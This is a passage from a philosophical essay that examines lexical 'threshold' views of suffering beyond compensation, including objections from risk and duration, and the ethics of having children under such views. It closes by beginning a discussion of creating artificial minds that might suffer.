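Bergman doubts that the two would feel nearly the same. Alexander makes a similar objection in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, and Bergman replied with an analogy. If you start at 1 and subtract a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, you can go on forever without getting down to 0.2. Similarly, an agony might keep getting milder without ever becoming one that happiness could compensate for.

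This works only if the steps keep shrinking. If a fire cools by a hundredth of a degree at a time, it reaches room temperature after finitely many steps, and one of those steps must take the suffering across the threshold. Bergman then has to say that this step greatly changes how the pain feels, although it hardly changes the fire. Some things do change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. Tsai described such a jump when certain nerves begin to respond to heat, but it comes where heat starts to hurt, far below agony. Bergman treats this as partly a scientific question, and he has no evidence of a second jump near the top of the scale.

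### Other sharp lines

Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that total utilitarians also draw a sharp line. He imagines a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, then a series of lives, each with one more second of pain than the one before. Somewhere in the series, one extra second turns a life worth living into one that isn't. A total utilitarian must say that a single life just before that point is better than a trillion lives just after it.

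So it can't be absurd in itself to say that one life is better than any number of nearly identical ones. But a total utilitarian also thinks that a second or two of pleasure for somebody else would make up for one person's life crossing the line, while on the threshold view nothing would. Thornley's parallel therefore doesn't answer his own case about S and S*.

Defenders of the threshold could instead give up completeness and say that one person suffering just above the threshold is neither better nor worse than a trillion people suffering just below it. They would then avoid the conclusion that we must choose the trillion. Thornley, following the philosophers Handfield and Rabinowicz, finds this sort of incomparability strange. Suppose one job requires 40 hours a week and another requires a minute less for the same salary. A rise in salary might make the longer job hard to compare with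 the shorter one, and a bigger rise would make it better. But however many people we add just below the threshold, their suffering never becomes worse than the one person's. Thornley finds it even odder that total utilitarians who give up completeness must accept that some number of roughly neutral lives is neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell.

The threshold might also be vague. Many good moral principles contain vague terms, such as the rule against experimenting on people without their informed consent. Handfield and Rabinowicz reply that even if it is unsettled where the line falls, some slight difference still matters more than any number of people, which is what people find hard to believe. Thornley notes Knutsson's point that completeness and transitivity have many versions for those who give up classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. One of these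 versions might block the objection, but revising logic is a large change to make just to defend a threshold.

Having many thresholds instead of one doesn't help much either. If agony ranks above severe pain, severe pain above moderate pain, and so on, any amount of pain at one level still counts for more than every amount at the level below. A weaker version says only that a large enough number of people at one level is worse than any number at the next level down. But given completeness, transitivity and separability, this implies that even one person at the higher level is worse than any number at the lower one, by the same repeated addition Mogensen used to get from ten billion tortured lives to one.

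### One hour less

Tsai's case sets suffering against suffering. He asks Bergman to compare two worlds:

| World | Suffering beyond the threshold | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | Seventy years | A trillion happy humans and a trillion happy pigs |
| B | Seventy years less one hour | A trillion humans and a trillion pigs who suffer just short of the threshold |

On the threshold view, B is better because it contains an hour less of the worst suffering. Total utilitarianism also recommends worlds with terrible suffering, but only when they contain enough happiness to make up for it, and B contains none.

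Alexander presents the same problem as a threat. A mugger will put one person through extreme suffering unless you put a million people through suffering that falls just short of it. If you accept the threshold view, you agree, and you would still agree however many more people the mugger added. Bergman objects that Alexander describes the million as suffering more in total, which is what they disagree about. The objection is fair, but the mugger's demand seems just as hard to accept if nobody mentions totals.

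Bergman told Tsai that he was much surer about refusing to accept torture in exchange for bliss than about trading one kind of suffering for another. He wondered whether some theory could refuse that exchange and still choose A. No theory that accepts transitivity and separability can. If A is better than B, then an hour of suffering beyond the threshold together with two trillion happy lives is better than two trillion lives just short of the threshold. We can add enough happiness to both sides to compensate for the two trillion bad lives, because they are below the threshold. The side with the bad lives is then no worse than nothing, so the side with the hour must be better than nothing. This contradicts the refusal, because that side contains only happiness and an hour that no happiness was supposed to compensate for.

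The severity of this problem depends on where the threshold is. If only the worst conceivable torture lies beyond it, we should create any amount of the terrible agonies below it to prevent one case of that torture. If the threshold is as low as a broken hip or the death of an unstunned shrimp, we might have to create far fewer kinds of agony. But then practically every large population contains suffering beyond compensation, and happiness has almost no influence on which population is better. Tsai points out that this is close to negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes only by their suffering. An intermediate threshold has both problems to some degree.

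Alexander considers a threshold for the *total* amount of suffering in the world instead of its intensity. Enough people suffering just short of agony would then be as bad as one person in agony, and the mugger would eventually have to stop. But if the world were just below the threshold, stepping on a toy brick could push it over, and no amount of joy would make up for that. This result is no easier to believe, and the view also gives up separability, because whether you may accept a poke with a paperclip in return for ice cream could depend on whether somebody broke a leg ten thousand years ago.

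### A second of agony

Duration raises a similar problem. Bergman first meant to say that no good can compensate for extreme suffering, however brief, but he found that he no longer trusted his intuitions about a second or a nanosecond of it. He points out that the first nanosecond of touching a hot pan probably doesn't feel like a nanosecond from the middle of an hour of touching it. He also suspects that very short durations would matter less even if the two felt the same.

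If every moment counts, one second of agony outweighs an eternity of disabling pain that stays just below the threshold. Tsai adds that the largest amounts of extreme suffering might then occur in fish, shrimp and flies, which are very numerous and may each suffer for only a few seconds.

If only longer episodes count, there has to be a minimum length. Suppose it is an hour. It would then be more important to prevent one hour-long cluster headache than a million five-minute ones, which Tsai finds odd. Happiness could make up for an attack of 59 minutes but not for one of 60. It could also make up for two forty-minute attacks with a short break between them. A minimum also conflicts with Bergman's claim that the same suffering for twice as long is exactly twice as bad.

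### Any chance at all

Hardly any choice leads to agony for certain, but almost every choice carries some chance of it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that no theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another can handle such chances well. Applied to the threshold view, his argument leaves three policies:

- *Accept no risk.* An act that might cause agony is wrong if the alternative is safe, however small the chance and however great the benefit.
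- *Accept any risk short of certainty.* Enough happiness can justify any chance of agony below 100%. Since nothing is ever quite certain, the threshold would then never affect a decision.
- *Accept risks up to a limit,* such as one in a million.

The limit runs into trouble when people act more than once, although it sounds the most sensible. Suppose a town plans two fireworks displays, each with a 0.7 in a million chance of burning somebody horribly. Under the limit, each display is permissible whether or not the other goes ahead, but holding both is forbidden because the combined chance is about 1.4 in a million. Those verdicts together violate the principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

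Someone could apply the limit to everything a person does over a lifetime. Huemer considers what this would mean for juries if convicting an innocent person were absolutely wrong. A jury might normally need to be 95% sure of guilt, but jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure the next time. If the limit covered everyone's actions together, each conviction anywhere would raise the standard for all the others.

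Another repair limits the risk that an act may impose on any one person. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier in a just war who can end it in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

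Bergman chooses the first policy. He argues that if a blissful life together with a one in ten billion chance of lifelong torture is good, then ten billion blissful lives together with one tortured life must be good too. He thinks the second claim is plainly false, so the first must be false. But someone who is sure that the first claim is true can use the same argument to conclude that the second is true. People accept small risks of terrible harm in much of their ordinary behaviour, such as driving, which supports the first claim.

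Thornley objects that this policy would govern even trivial choices. Before choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, you would have to work out which one led to the smaller amount of extreme suffering, on average across the possible outcomes. You could consider which flavour you preferred only if the two amounts were exactly equal, which they almost never would be. The second number in Bergman's pairs, which records happiness, would therefore almost never affect a choice.

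The policy also makes it much harder to stay undecided about where the threshold is. Bergman suggests spreading our confidence over several possible thresholds. But if every chance counts, then even a 1% chance that no good can compensate for a broken hip is enough to make preventing broken hips more important than any amount of happiness. In practice, we would have to act on the lowest threshold that anyone takes seriously.

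### From tiny risks to certainty

Thornley also uses risk to strengthen his first case, with an argument that doesn't assume S* feels almost the same as S. He starts with S and G, then adds a tiny chance that the suffering will be S* instead of S and, in return, makes the good population enormously better. Most people would call that an improvement. He then repeats the step, adding the same tiny chance and another enormous improvement each time. If each step adds one in a million, a million steps make S* certain. By transitivity, S* with a sufficiently good population is better than S with G, which the threshold view denies.

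Thornley gives the longer version in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, which is about the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proofs that no ranking of populations can meet a few very plausible conditions. The proofs assume that a series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. This assumption can be false for rankings that use lists of numbers, so the proofs don't rule them out. In such a ranking, for instance, there may be no series of slight steps from a life with only bearable harm to one with debilitating harm. Thornley replies that the *chance* of a worse life can still increase in slight steps, even if welfare can't fall that way.

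He therefore replaces two of Arrhenius's conditions with weaker ones. One requires only that raising enough other lives from barely good to very good can compensate for some tiny increase in a person's risk of debilitating harm. The increase could be 10<sup>−100</sup>. If someone had flipped a coin with that chance of landing heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would still be below 10<sup>−73</sup>.

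Bergman admits that he is inclined to round such chances down to zero, and this is a reasonable ground for suspicion. If we treat 10<sup>−100</sup> as nothing, we will accept each step and fail to notice that 10<sup>100</sup> of them add up to certainty. But the argument doesn't depend on chances that small. People knowingly accept risks of one in a million, and most don't seem to confuse these risks with zero.

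### Ignoring small chances

Several philosophers have proposed that people may ignore chances that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this would let absolute moral rules give useful guidance about risky choices. It would also deal with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth paying for. For the threshold view, ignoring small chances would resolve the ice cream case.

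But this is another limit on risk, so Huemer's objection applies again. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, eight billion people could each do something with a one-in-two-million chance of causing agony. The expected result would be about four thousand victims, and nobody would have had a reason to hold back.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend the claim that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. They argue that people who believe this can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory. Putting a ceiling on the value of happiness is one way to do this. In the earlier example, no number of happy lives could compensate for torture that was certain to happen, which counted as a loss of 2 points. But a 10% chance of that torture is an expected loss of only 0.2 points, which a single happy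 life, worth 0.5, would outweigh. A ceiling therefore handles small risks sensibly, but its drawbacks remain.

Another reply to the ice cream example is that we usually have no idea which flavour leads to more agony. If our evidence is too vague to favour either, there may be no fact about which is riskier, and we can choose the one that brings more happiness after all. *Lexical priority in practice*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering doesn't commit anyone to focusing narrowly on it, since the same person might give equally strong priority to preventing premature death or violations of rights. Investigating ice cream flavours would also be a poor way to reduce suffering. These replies make the view easier to live by, but it still implies that a known difference in risk of one in a trillion trillion would matter more than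 all the pleasure in the world.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds a similar problem in public policy. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that we should guard against catastrophe even when the evidence is uncertain. Some philosophers interpret it as a ranking that puts avoiding catastrophe first. Stefánsson argues that any such ranking allows people to choose in circles, paralyses them, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. Bergman's pairs avoid circular choices, but Thornley's cases suggest that they have the third problem.

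### An enormous but finite weight

After discussing these cases with Thornley and Tsai, Bergman said he had moved partway towards thinking that his main claim was wrong. He gave up hope of finding a theory that would choose World A, and he no longer wanted to rely on what the ideal chooser might say about it. His claim then depended on the possibility that suffering on one side of the threshold feels radically different from suffering on the other. He thinks it would more or less disprove his claim if small changes in the cause of a pain always produced small changes in how it feels.

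Thornley suggests that we could keep most of what Bergman wanted by saying that only trillions upon trillions of years of bliss would compensate for a second of cluster headache. Agony would then have an enormous but finite weight, and no line would separate it from milder pain. Huemer describes how to apply such weights to risks. If a harm that is sure to happen has weight *W*, a chance *p* of it has weight *p* × *W*.

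Suppose an hour of agony has as much weight as a trillion happy years. Everyone now alive would have fewer happy years than that in total, even if each person had a hundred, so preventing agony would still come first in nearly every real decision. But if choosing vanilla added a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of such an hour, the extra risk would weigh about as much as a third of a second of happiness, so you could still choose vanilla.

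But a finite weight avoids the implausible results of the threshold view only if it is fairly modest by the standards of this debate. If an hour of agony weighed as much as 10<sup>50</sup> happy years, the same tiny risk would outweigh 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and the ice cream example would be a problem again. Weights with billions of digits are stranger still. One reader of Bergman's essay pointed out that they imply billions of levels of suffering, each ten times as bad as the one below. We should then be willing to give everyone on Earth a terrible headache to spare one person a headache ten levels worse.

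The finite view, with a modest weight, seems the better of the two. It explains why almost nobody would accept Bergman's offer of torture followed by bliss, and it doesn't require a point at which one more degree or minute makes all happiness irrelevant.

The two views still differ when the numbers are very large. Suppose a future contains a million hours of agony and a hundred million billion people who each enjoy a hundred happy years. If one hour of agony weighs as much as a trillion happy years, the agony weighs as much as 10<sup>18</sup> happy years, and these people have 10<sup>19</sup>. On the finite view, this future is much better than an empty one. On the threshold view, it is worse than an empty one if an hour of that agony is beyond compensation, and adding more happy people would never change that.

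## Having children who may suffer beyond compensation

A couple who decide not to have a child deprive no one of anything, but if they have a child whose life goes as the infant's did, that child suffers.

### The procreation asymmetry

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, describes a happy life as a *noncomparative* benefit. Like Parfit, he thinks that it is good for the person who lives it without being better for her than never existing, and that a miserable life is bad in the same way. The two cases seem exactly alike except that one life is good and the other is bad, yet most people hold both of these beliefs:

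- If a person's life would not be worth living, that is a strong moral reason not to create that person.
- If a person's life would be worth living, that alone is no moral reason to create that person.

McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry in 1981. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who had raised the issue in the 1960s, described the view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, cites John Broome's example that when governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, they count the well-being of the people whose lives they will save but ignore that of all those people's future descendants, which would usually add up to much more. Broome argued against the neutral attitude for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels drawn to it.

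### Goods that cancel and goods that give reasons

Every life contains some pain. If a child's future pains count against having it and its pleasures count for nothing, the case is always against having a child, however happy it would be. Almost everyone who accepts the asymmetry thinks it is permissible to have a happy child, so on their view the child's happiness must count for something.

McMahan suggests that goods can affect a decision to have a child in two ways. They have a *cancelling* function if they make up for the bad things in the same life, so that these no longer count against creating it. They have a *reason-giving* function if they count in favour of creating it. The asymmetry requires the goods in a possible child's life to cancel without giving reasons. If a child's life would contain 10 units of bad and 70 of good, the first 10 units of good cancel the bad, and the other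 60 make no difference to whether anyone should have the child.

McMahan finds this "strikingly ad hoc". When we decide how to treat people who already exist, a benefit can both make up for a harm and give us a reason to act. It is hard to see why the same benefit should do only one of these when the person doesn't exist yet.

One way out is to accept that the goods in a person's life give us a reason to create them, but a weak one. Most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to give someone an equal benefit. Applied to creating people, this means that the reason not to create a miserable person is stronger than the reason to create a happy one. But if there is some reason to create each happy person, then for some number of happy people, we would have more reason to create them than to save the life of someone who already exists. In 2009 McMahan found this very difficult to believe.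 In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) accepts the weaker asymmetry anyway, because he thinks that common beliefs about creating people are probably impossible to reconcile and that some of them must be given up.

Frick defends the original asymmetry. He thinks McMahan's puzzle arises from treating well-being as something to maximize. On Frick's view, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and he compares having a child to making a promise. If you make a promise, you should keep it. That gives you no reason to make more promises just to keep them, but it does give you a reason not to make one you will break. Similarly, we have reason to ensure that if someone exists, their life goes well. We can satisfy this by having a child whose life goes well or by having no child, and we fail only if we create someone whose life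 goes badly.

This also explains how goods can cancel bads. Frick imagines a professional tennis player deciding whether to play an amateur in public. Losing would be humiliating, and winning would bring no glory because everyone expects it. The points he wins therefore give him no reason to play, but they can still make up for the points he loses, because only losing the match is humiliating. If he is going to win, he can play for some other reason, such as raising money for charity. Similarly, parents can have a child because they want a family, provided that the child's life will be worth living.

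The tennis example shows that cancelling without giving reasons can be coherent. It doesn't show that well-being matters only in this conditional way, and someone who thinks that happiness makes the world better will deny that it does. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the later version of the account, from Frick's (2020) *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, though they think it more plausible than earlier attempts.

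### When goods cancel some bads but not the worst

On the threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of good can compensate for it. A child's later happiness can make up for its earaches and heartbreaks, but if its life also includes suffering beyond compensation, that suffering still counts against creating the child.

McMahan also mentions the possibility that goods may count for less than equally large bads when we are deciding whether to create someone. The philosopher Frances Kamm, for instance, suggests that we should not create people at will unless we have good reason to expect them to have a certain number of years in reasonable health. A life's net value might then have to be well above zero before it was permissible to start it. The table compares four views about three possible children, using invented numbers. The right-hand column follows the threshold view.

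| Child | Bad things | Good things | Goods cancel in full | Goods cancel at half weight | Goods cancel nothing | Goods cancel in full, except the worst suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10, all ordinary | +70 | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not cancelled | Cancelled |
| B | −40, all ordinary | +60 | Cancelled | Not cancelled | Not cancelled | Cancelled |
| C | −10 ordinary, −30 agony | +90 | Cancelled | Cancelled | Not cancelled | Not cancelled |

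Discounting therefore counts against having Child B, whose life would mix ordinary troubles with slightly more joys, while the threshold view counts against having Child C, whose life would be better overall by ordinary measures. The threshold view would count against having C even if the good things in C's life came to +90,000.

Discounting has the awkward consequence that creating four people with lives worth living can be worse than creating one baby who dies in agony. McMahan admits his own view may share this consequence. If good counts at half weight, each child like B leaves 10 units of bad uncancelled, so four leave 40. The infant from the earlier table, with 31 units of bad and 1 of good, leaves 30.5. The threshold view avoids this result because it treats B's happiness as fully cancelling B's troubles. But it makes the reason against creating C stronger than the reason against creating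 any number of people whose lives are slightly bad throughout.

The timing of the goods may matter too. McMahan thinks the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on memory, character and other psychological links to their future self. A newborn has almost no such links to the adult it will become. So he thinks pleasures within the next few hours can compensate a baby for a pain, but goods at the age of thirty cannot.

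This resembles the argument from infancy that Simmons constructs for Schopenhauer, but McMahan doesn't conclude that nobody's life is worth starting. He thinks the reason to prevent suffering in a being who doesn't yet exist must be impersonal, meaning that the suffering would make the world worse, not that preventing it would be better for anyone. If so, the good in the adult's life should be able to offset the suffering impersonally, even though that good comes too late to compensate the baby.

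### Shiffrin's falling gold

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to creating people even when the benefits make up for the harms. In her example, as Frick recounts it, a rich man wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot land there or contact them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. Treatment costs the man much less than $5 million, and he agrees that he is better off overall.

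Shiffrin still thinks the rich man did something seriously wrong. She contrasts him with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious driver's arm while pulling her out of a car about to explode. The rescuer hurts the driver to save her from something worse, but the rich man risked injuring people who needed nothing from him. Parents seem more like the rich man. Their child was in no danger before they conceived it, its life is sure to include pain and illness, and nobody could ask for its consent first.

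This argument doesn't require any harm to be beyond compensation, since the islander has been repaid many times over. It asks whether one person may seriously harm another, without his agreement, to benefit him. But the argument is harder to answer if the harm is beyond compensation. If the gold had set the islander's house on fire and he had died of his burns after a month in agony, the value of the cube would be no defence, whether it was $5 million or $5 billion.

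Frick thinks Shiffrin has misidentified what separates the two cases. The driver was unconscious and could not have consented, whereas the islanders could have decided for themselves if the rich man had been able to reach them. Frick imagines a distant doctor who can save your leg only by amputating your hand by remote control, and does so without asking you. The doctor prevents a greater harm, as the rescuer did, but he clearly wrongs you. Frick suggests that he wrongs you by overriding your will. Nobody has a will to override before they exist, so Frick thinks creating a child is closer to rescuing the driver.

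The amputation case shows that preventing a greater harm isn't always enough to justify hurting someone, but not that we may hurt people for their benefit whenever they can't be asked. Suppose the rich man finds an islander in a coma and can leave her the gold only by breaking her arm. She has no more say than the driver did, but most people would still think he should leave her alone. Shiffrin's distinction explains this judgment better than Frick's.

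Frick also uses the bioethicist David DeGrazia's distinction between *imposing* a harm on a child and *exposing* the child to it. Parents who send their daughter to school expose her to bullying, humiliation and other children's colds, but they don't impose these on her, and school is usually well worth the risk. Most of what goes wrong in a life is like this, since it happens years later through accidents or other people's choices. Frick accepts that conditions present from birth, such as spina bifida, are different. Parents would still need a very good reason to send their daughter to a school where some pupils were burnt alive each year, even if her own risk was small. The distinction makes the risk of ordinary harms easier to justify, but we still have to ask how much risk of the worst harms is acceptable.

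Häyry (2024), in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, notes that Shiffrin herself has never concluded that people should stop having children. She used the argument mainly to support "wrongful life" lawsuits, including suits by people whose lives are worth living.

### Benatar's four cells

The South African philosopher David Benatar does draw that conclusion. He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which the same person never does:

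| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

Never existing is better in the top row, which compares pain. Benatar says existing has no advantage in the bottom row, which compares pleasure, because the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it.

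The amount of pain makes no difference to this reasoning. A life of eighty blissful years and a single pinprick contains something bad that never existing would have avoided, and the bliss gives it no advantage over never existing. Benatar therefore doesn't need a category of suffering beyond compensation. In McMahan's terms, he gives the goods in a possible person's life no cancelling weight, as in the "Goods cancel nothing" column of the table of three children. The pinprick counts against creating the person unless the birth does enough good for other people.

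Benatar supports the four cells by pointing out that they would explain the asymmetry, our belief that people have a duty not to create someone who will suffer but no duty to create someone who will be happy. They would also explain why we find it odd to say that a couple should have a child for the child's own sake. But these beliefs don't require all four cells, because Frick's conditional reasons also explain them and permit parents to have happy children.

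McMahan questions whether Benatar can say for whose sake the absence of pain is good. Benatar observes that we don't feel regret for the sake of people who would have been happy but never existed. McMahan answers that we can't feel relief for the sake of people who would have been miserable but never existed either, since there are no such people. The absence of pain could be good impersonally, because it makes the world better. But then the absence of pleasure should make the world worse, unless something explains the difference. Benatar told McMahan that his own argument doesn't depend on impersonal value, so it is unclear what kind of good he means.

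Even someone who accepts every cell of Benatar's table might reject his conclusion that never existing is better. Suppose a life would contain 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If the absence of that pain is worth +10 and the absence of the pleasure is worth 0, never existing scores +10, while existing scores +20 (30 − 10). To block this calculation, Benatar has to insist that a pleasure, however great, is no better than its absence when nobody is deprived of it, which is very close to the conclusion he wants to prove.

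A simpler reply is that most people are glad to be alive. The person whose life is blissful except for a pinprick would say that the bliss was worth it, and it is hard to see who could judge better. Benatar also claims that "even the best lives are very bad". People's satisfaction with their lives is direct evidence against that, although they may overrate their lives. It counts less directly against the four cells, because someone can be glad to exist and also agree that she would have missed nothing if she hadn't. Benatar adds that a life can be good enough to continue even if it wasn't good enough to start.

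People's approval of their own lives is a weaker reply to Shiffrin and to the threshold view. Shiffrin thinks the injured islander was wronged even though he was glad of his gold. Most people who say their lives were worth starting have never been burnt or tortured, so they are reporting that good things made up for ordinary troubles, which the threshold view allows. Their reports also leave out those who died too young to have an opinion, such as the infant who lived four days.

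### Parfit and the distant descendant

Häyry argues that Parfit needed only two more premises to reach *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her child a bad start, though his life will be worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with better prospects. It seems that she should have waited, but her choice wasn't worse for the child she had, who would otherwise never have existed. This is the nonidentity problem.

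Parfit also favoured saying that we benefit people in the distant future if they would never have had their good lives without our choices. Häyry applies the same idea to harm. He imagines careful, well-off parents whose children flourish. Centuries later, one of their descendants has a life not worth living, and this person would never have existed if the original couple had been childless. Häyry would excuse the couple if nobody could have foreseen this, but he thinks we can foresee that something like it will happen. To reach antinatalism, he adds two premises:

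- Every family line will eventually produce a life not worth living.
- We should not routinely sacrifice one person, or a few, to benefit many others.

Given these premises, every couple who have children contribute to a terrible life, and the happiness of the rest of the family can't justify it. The argument is about whole lives that are not worth living. It doesn't need to claim that their suffering is beyond compensation, because the second premise already rules out making up for it with other people's happiness. Häyry presents the argument to show how little Parfit would have had to add, not to defend antinatalism.

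The factual premise is plausible for families that last long enough. If each descendant has two children and no relatives marry each other, a couple will have about two million descendants over twenty generations. At a risk of one in a million each, we would expect about two of them to have such lives. But each person in the twentieth generation also has about a million ancestors from the first couple's time. If the couple had been childless, most of those other ancestors' families would have carried on with different partners. Häyry is right that a particular unlucky descendant would not have existed, but somebody else would probably have existed instead and faced the same risk. In a population of stable size, two fewer children now means roughly two fewer people in each later generation, or forty over twenty generations, so remaining childless would reduce the expected number of terrible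 lives by about 0.00004.

The normative premise is also doubtful. A descendant who has a terrible disease through bad luck isn't being used to make anyone else happy, so "sacrifice" may be the wrong word. Parfit distinguished such cases from torturing a child for the benefit of millions, and he came to accept that the good in other lives can outweigh one wretched life. He therefore rejected one of the two premises he would have needed to add to his view to reach antinatalism.

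### The risk of one birth

No couple can be certain that their child will never suffer beyond compensation. Let *p* be the chance that it will. Let *good* be the value of the child's life if it escapes such suffering, and *bad* the amount by which its life falls below zero if it doesn't. If both are ordinary numbers, having the child is good on balance, leaving aside its effects on others, when

(1 − *p*) × *good* > *p* × *bad*.

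Suppose *p* is one in a million. The left side is 0.999999 × *good*, and the right side is 0.000001 × *bad*. Having the child is then good on balance unless the terrible life is about a million times as bad as the good life is good. If the good life would contain eighty happy years, the calculation for different values of *bad* comes out like this:

| How bad the terrible life is, in happy years | Expected good | Expected bad | Balance |
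|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 80 | 1 | about +79 |
| 80 million | about 80 | 80 | about 0 |
| 1 billion | about 80 | 1,000 | about −920 |
| 1 trillion | about 80 | 1 million | about −999,920 |
| No number is enough | about 80 | Outranks any good | Against |

In the ice cream example, a single hour of agony had the same weight as a trillion happy years. With that weight, you could still choose vanilla despite a tiny extra risk, but you could have a child only if the risk was below about one in 12.5 billion. A finite weight therefore isn't enough to make having a child all right. If the risk is one in a million, the weight has to be below about 80 million happy years, which is still the happiness of a million good lives.

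The value of *p* depends on where the threshold is. If only the most extreme torture lies beyond it, one in a million might be too high for a child born somewhere peaceful. If cluster headache also lies beyond it, one in a million is surely too low, because at that rate only about eight thousand people now alive would ever have the disorder, and a single survey found 1,604 of them. With *p* at one in a thousand, having a child is good on balance only if about 80,000 happy years would outweigh the terrible life.

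On a strict threshold view, none of these figures matters, because any chance of suffering beyond compensation decides against having the child. Having the child raises the expected number of lives with such suffering from zero to *p*, and any increase is decisive, whether *p* is one in ten or one in a trillion trillion. Lexical views have this problem with small risks everywhere, but here it would condemn something that most people do.

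The child's effect on other people's suffering can change the strict view's verdict, even though the parents' joy can't. Suppose a couple's child has a one in a million risk of agony and a one in ten thousand chance of sparing someone else equal agony, perhaps by becoming an anaesthetist. The strict view then favours having the child. It would favour this even if the child were certain to suffer beyond compensation, as long as the child spared two other people the same suffering. People who adopt the threshold because they think nobody should suffer for others' sake will find that hard to accept.

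In *The asymmetry*, Ralf Bader argues that it is wrong to start a miserable life, meaning one that would be better the sooner it ended. He reasons that someone committed to cutting such a life short whenever that would improve it, and able to do so at any moment, would have to stop it before it began. Nothing similar counts against starting a happy life. When the outcome is uncertain, Bader looks at the life's expected value, so on his view a good chance of happiness can make up for a small chance of misery.

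This works if values are ordinary numbers. But if some agony outranks all happiness, no expected pleasure can make up for the small added chance of that agony with each extra day of life. The life's prospects would then be better the sooner it ended. Bader's principle would rule out starting such a life, so his account does not defend having children against the threshold view.

About 130 million children are born each year. If each has a one in a million chance of a life with suffering beyond compensation, we should expect about 130 such lives among them. The one in a million is invented for illustration, and at one in a thousand the figure would be 130,000. Each couple can truthfully say that their own child will almost certainly be spared, but it is practically certain that some children won't be. If each of the 130 lives is as bad as a million happy years are good, 130 million happy years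 would balance the 130 lives, and the other children's lives contain about 10 billion. On the strict threshold view, those 10 billion happy years do not offset that suffering at all.

Frick asks what parents could say to one of the unlucky children. If the child might have been healthy, they could say they took a gamble that was very likely to turn out well for *him*. But some genetic conditions come from the particular sperm or egg that a person grew from, and that person could not have existed without that sperm or egg. Suppose one sperm in a thousand carries such a condition. Although the parents had a 999 in 1,000 chance of having a happy child, the child who grew from the affected sperm could never have been happy.

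Frick thinks the parents' decision can still be justified. We also let people who take reasonable care do things that expose strangers to small risks and bring those strangers no benefit. He compares people's objections one by one, giving each less weight the less likely the harm was. The unlucky child's objection is very serious but also very improbable, while a ban on having children would certainly deprive people of one of the most important parts of their lives. He concludes that nobody could reasonably reject a rule allowing people to have children. But this weighting assumes that a small enough chance of a terrible life can matter less than a certain loss of happiness. A strict defender of the threshold denies that, and would have to say that no amount of care by the parents makes the risk acceptable.

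## Creating artificial minds that may suffer

Careful parents can tell an unlucky child that they had almost no control over what went wrong. A company that built an artificial mind would have less of an excuse, because it would have chosen most of what went into that mind. It could also run a million copies of it.

It is very uncertain whether anyone will ever be in this position. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on *digital minds*, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert thought it 90% likely that such systems are possible in principle. Their median estimate of the chance that somebody will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

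*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that most academic experts thought existing AI systems were not yet conscious. According to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), about 17% of Americans think some current AI is sentient, almost the same share as in 2021.

The disagreement arises partly because theories of consciousness differ about what experience depends on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts the theories into five levels, according to whether they tie experience to a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its being a living organism, or its relation to an environment. The paper's method combines a person's confidence in each level with the evidence about a particular system. Someone who thinks the right computations are enough might give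 an AI system a fair chance of being conscious, while someone who thinks only organisms have experiences will give the same system almost none.

A conscious system might also be content. Caviola and Saad's experts disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance, though they leaned slightly towards good. The optimists expected people to design such minds for well-being, while the pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

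### How making a digital mind differs from having a child

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several ways in which digital minds could have far better lives than people do. Most of these could also allow them to suffer far more.

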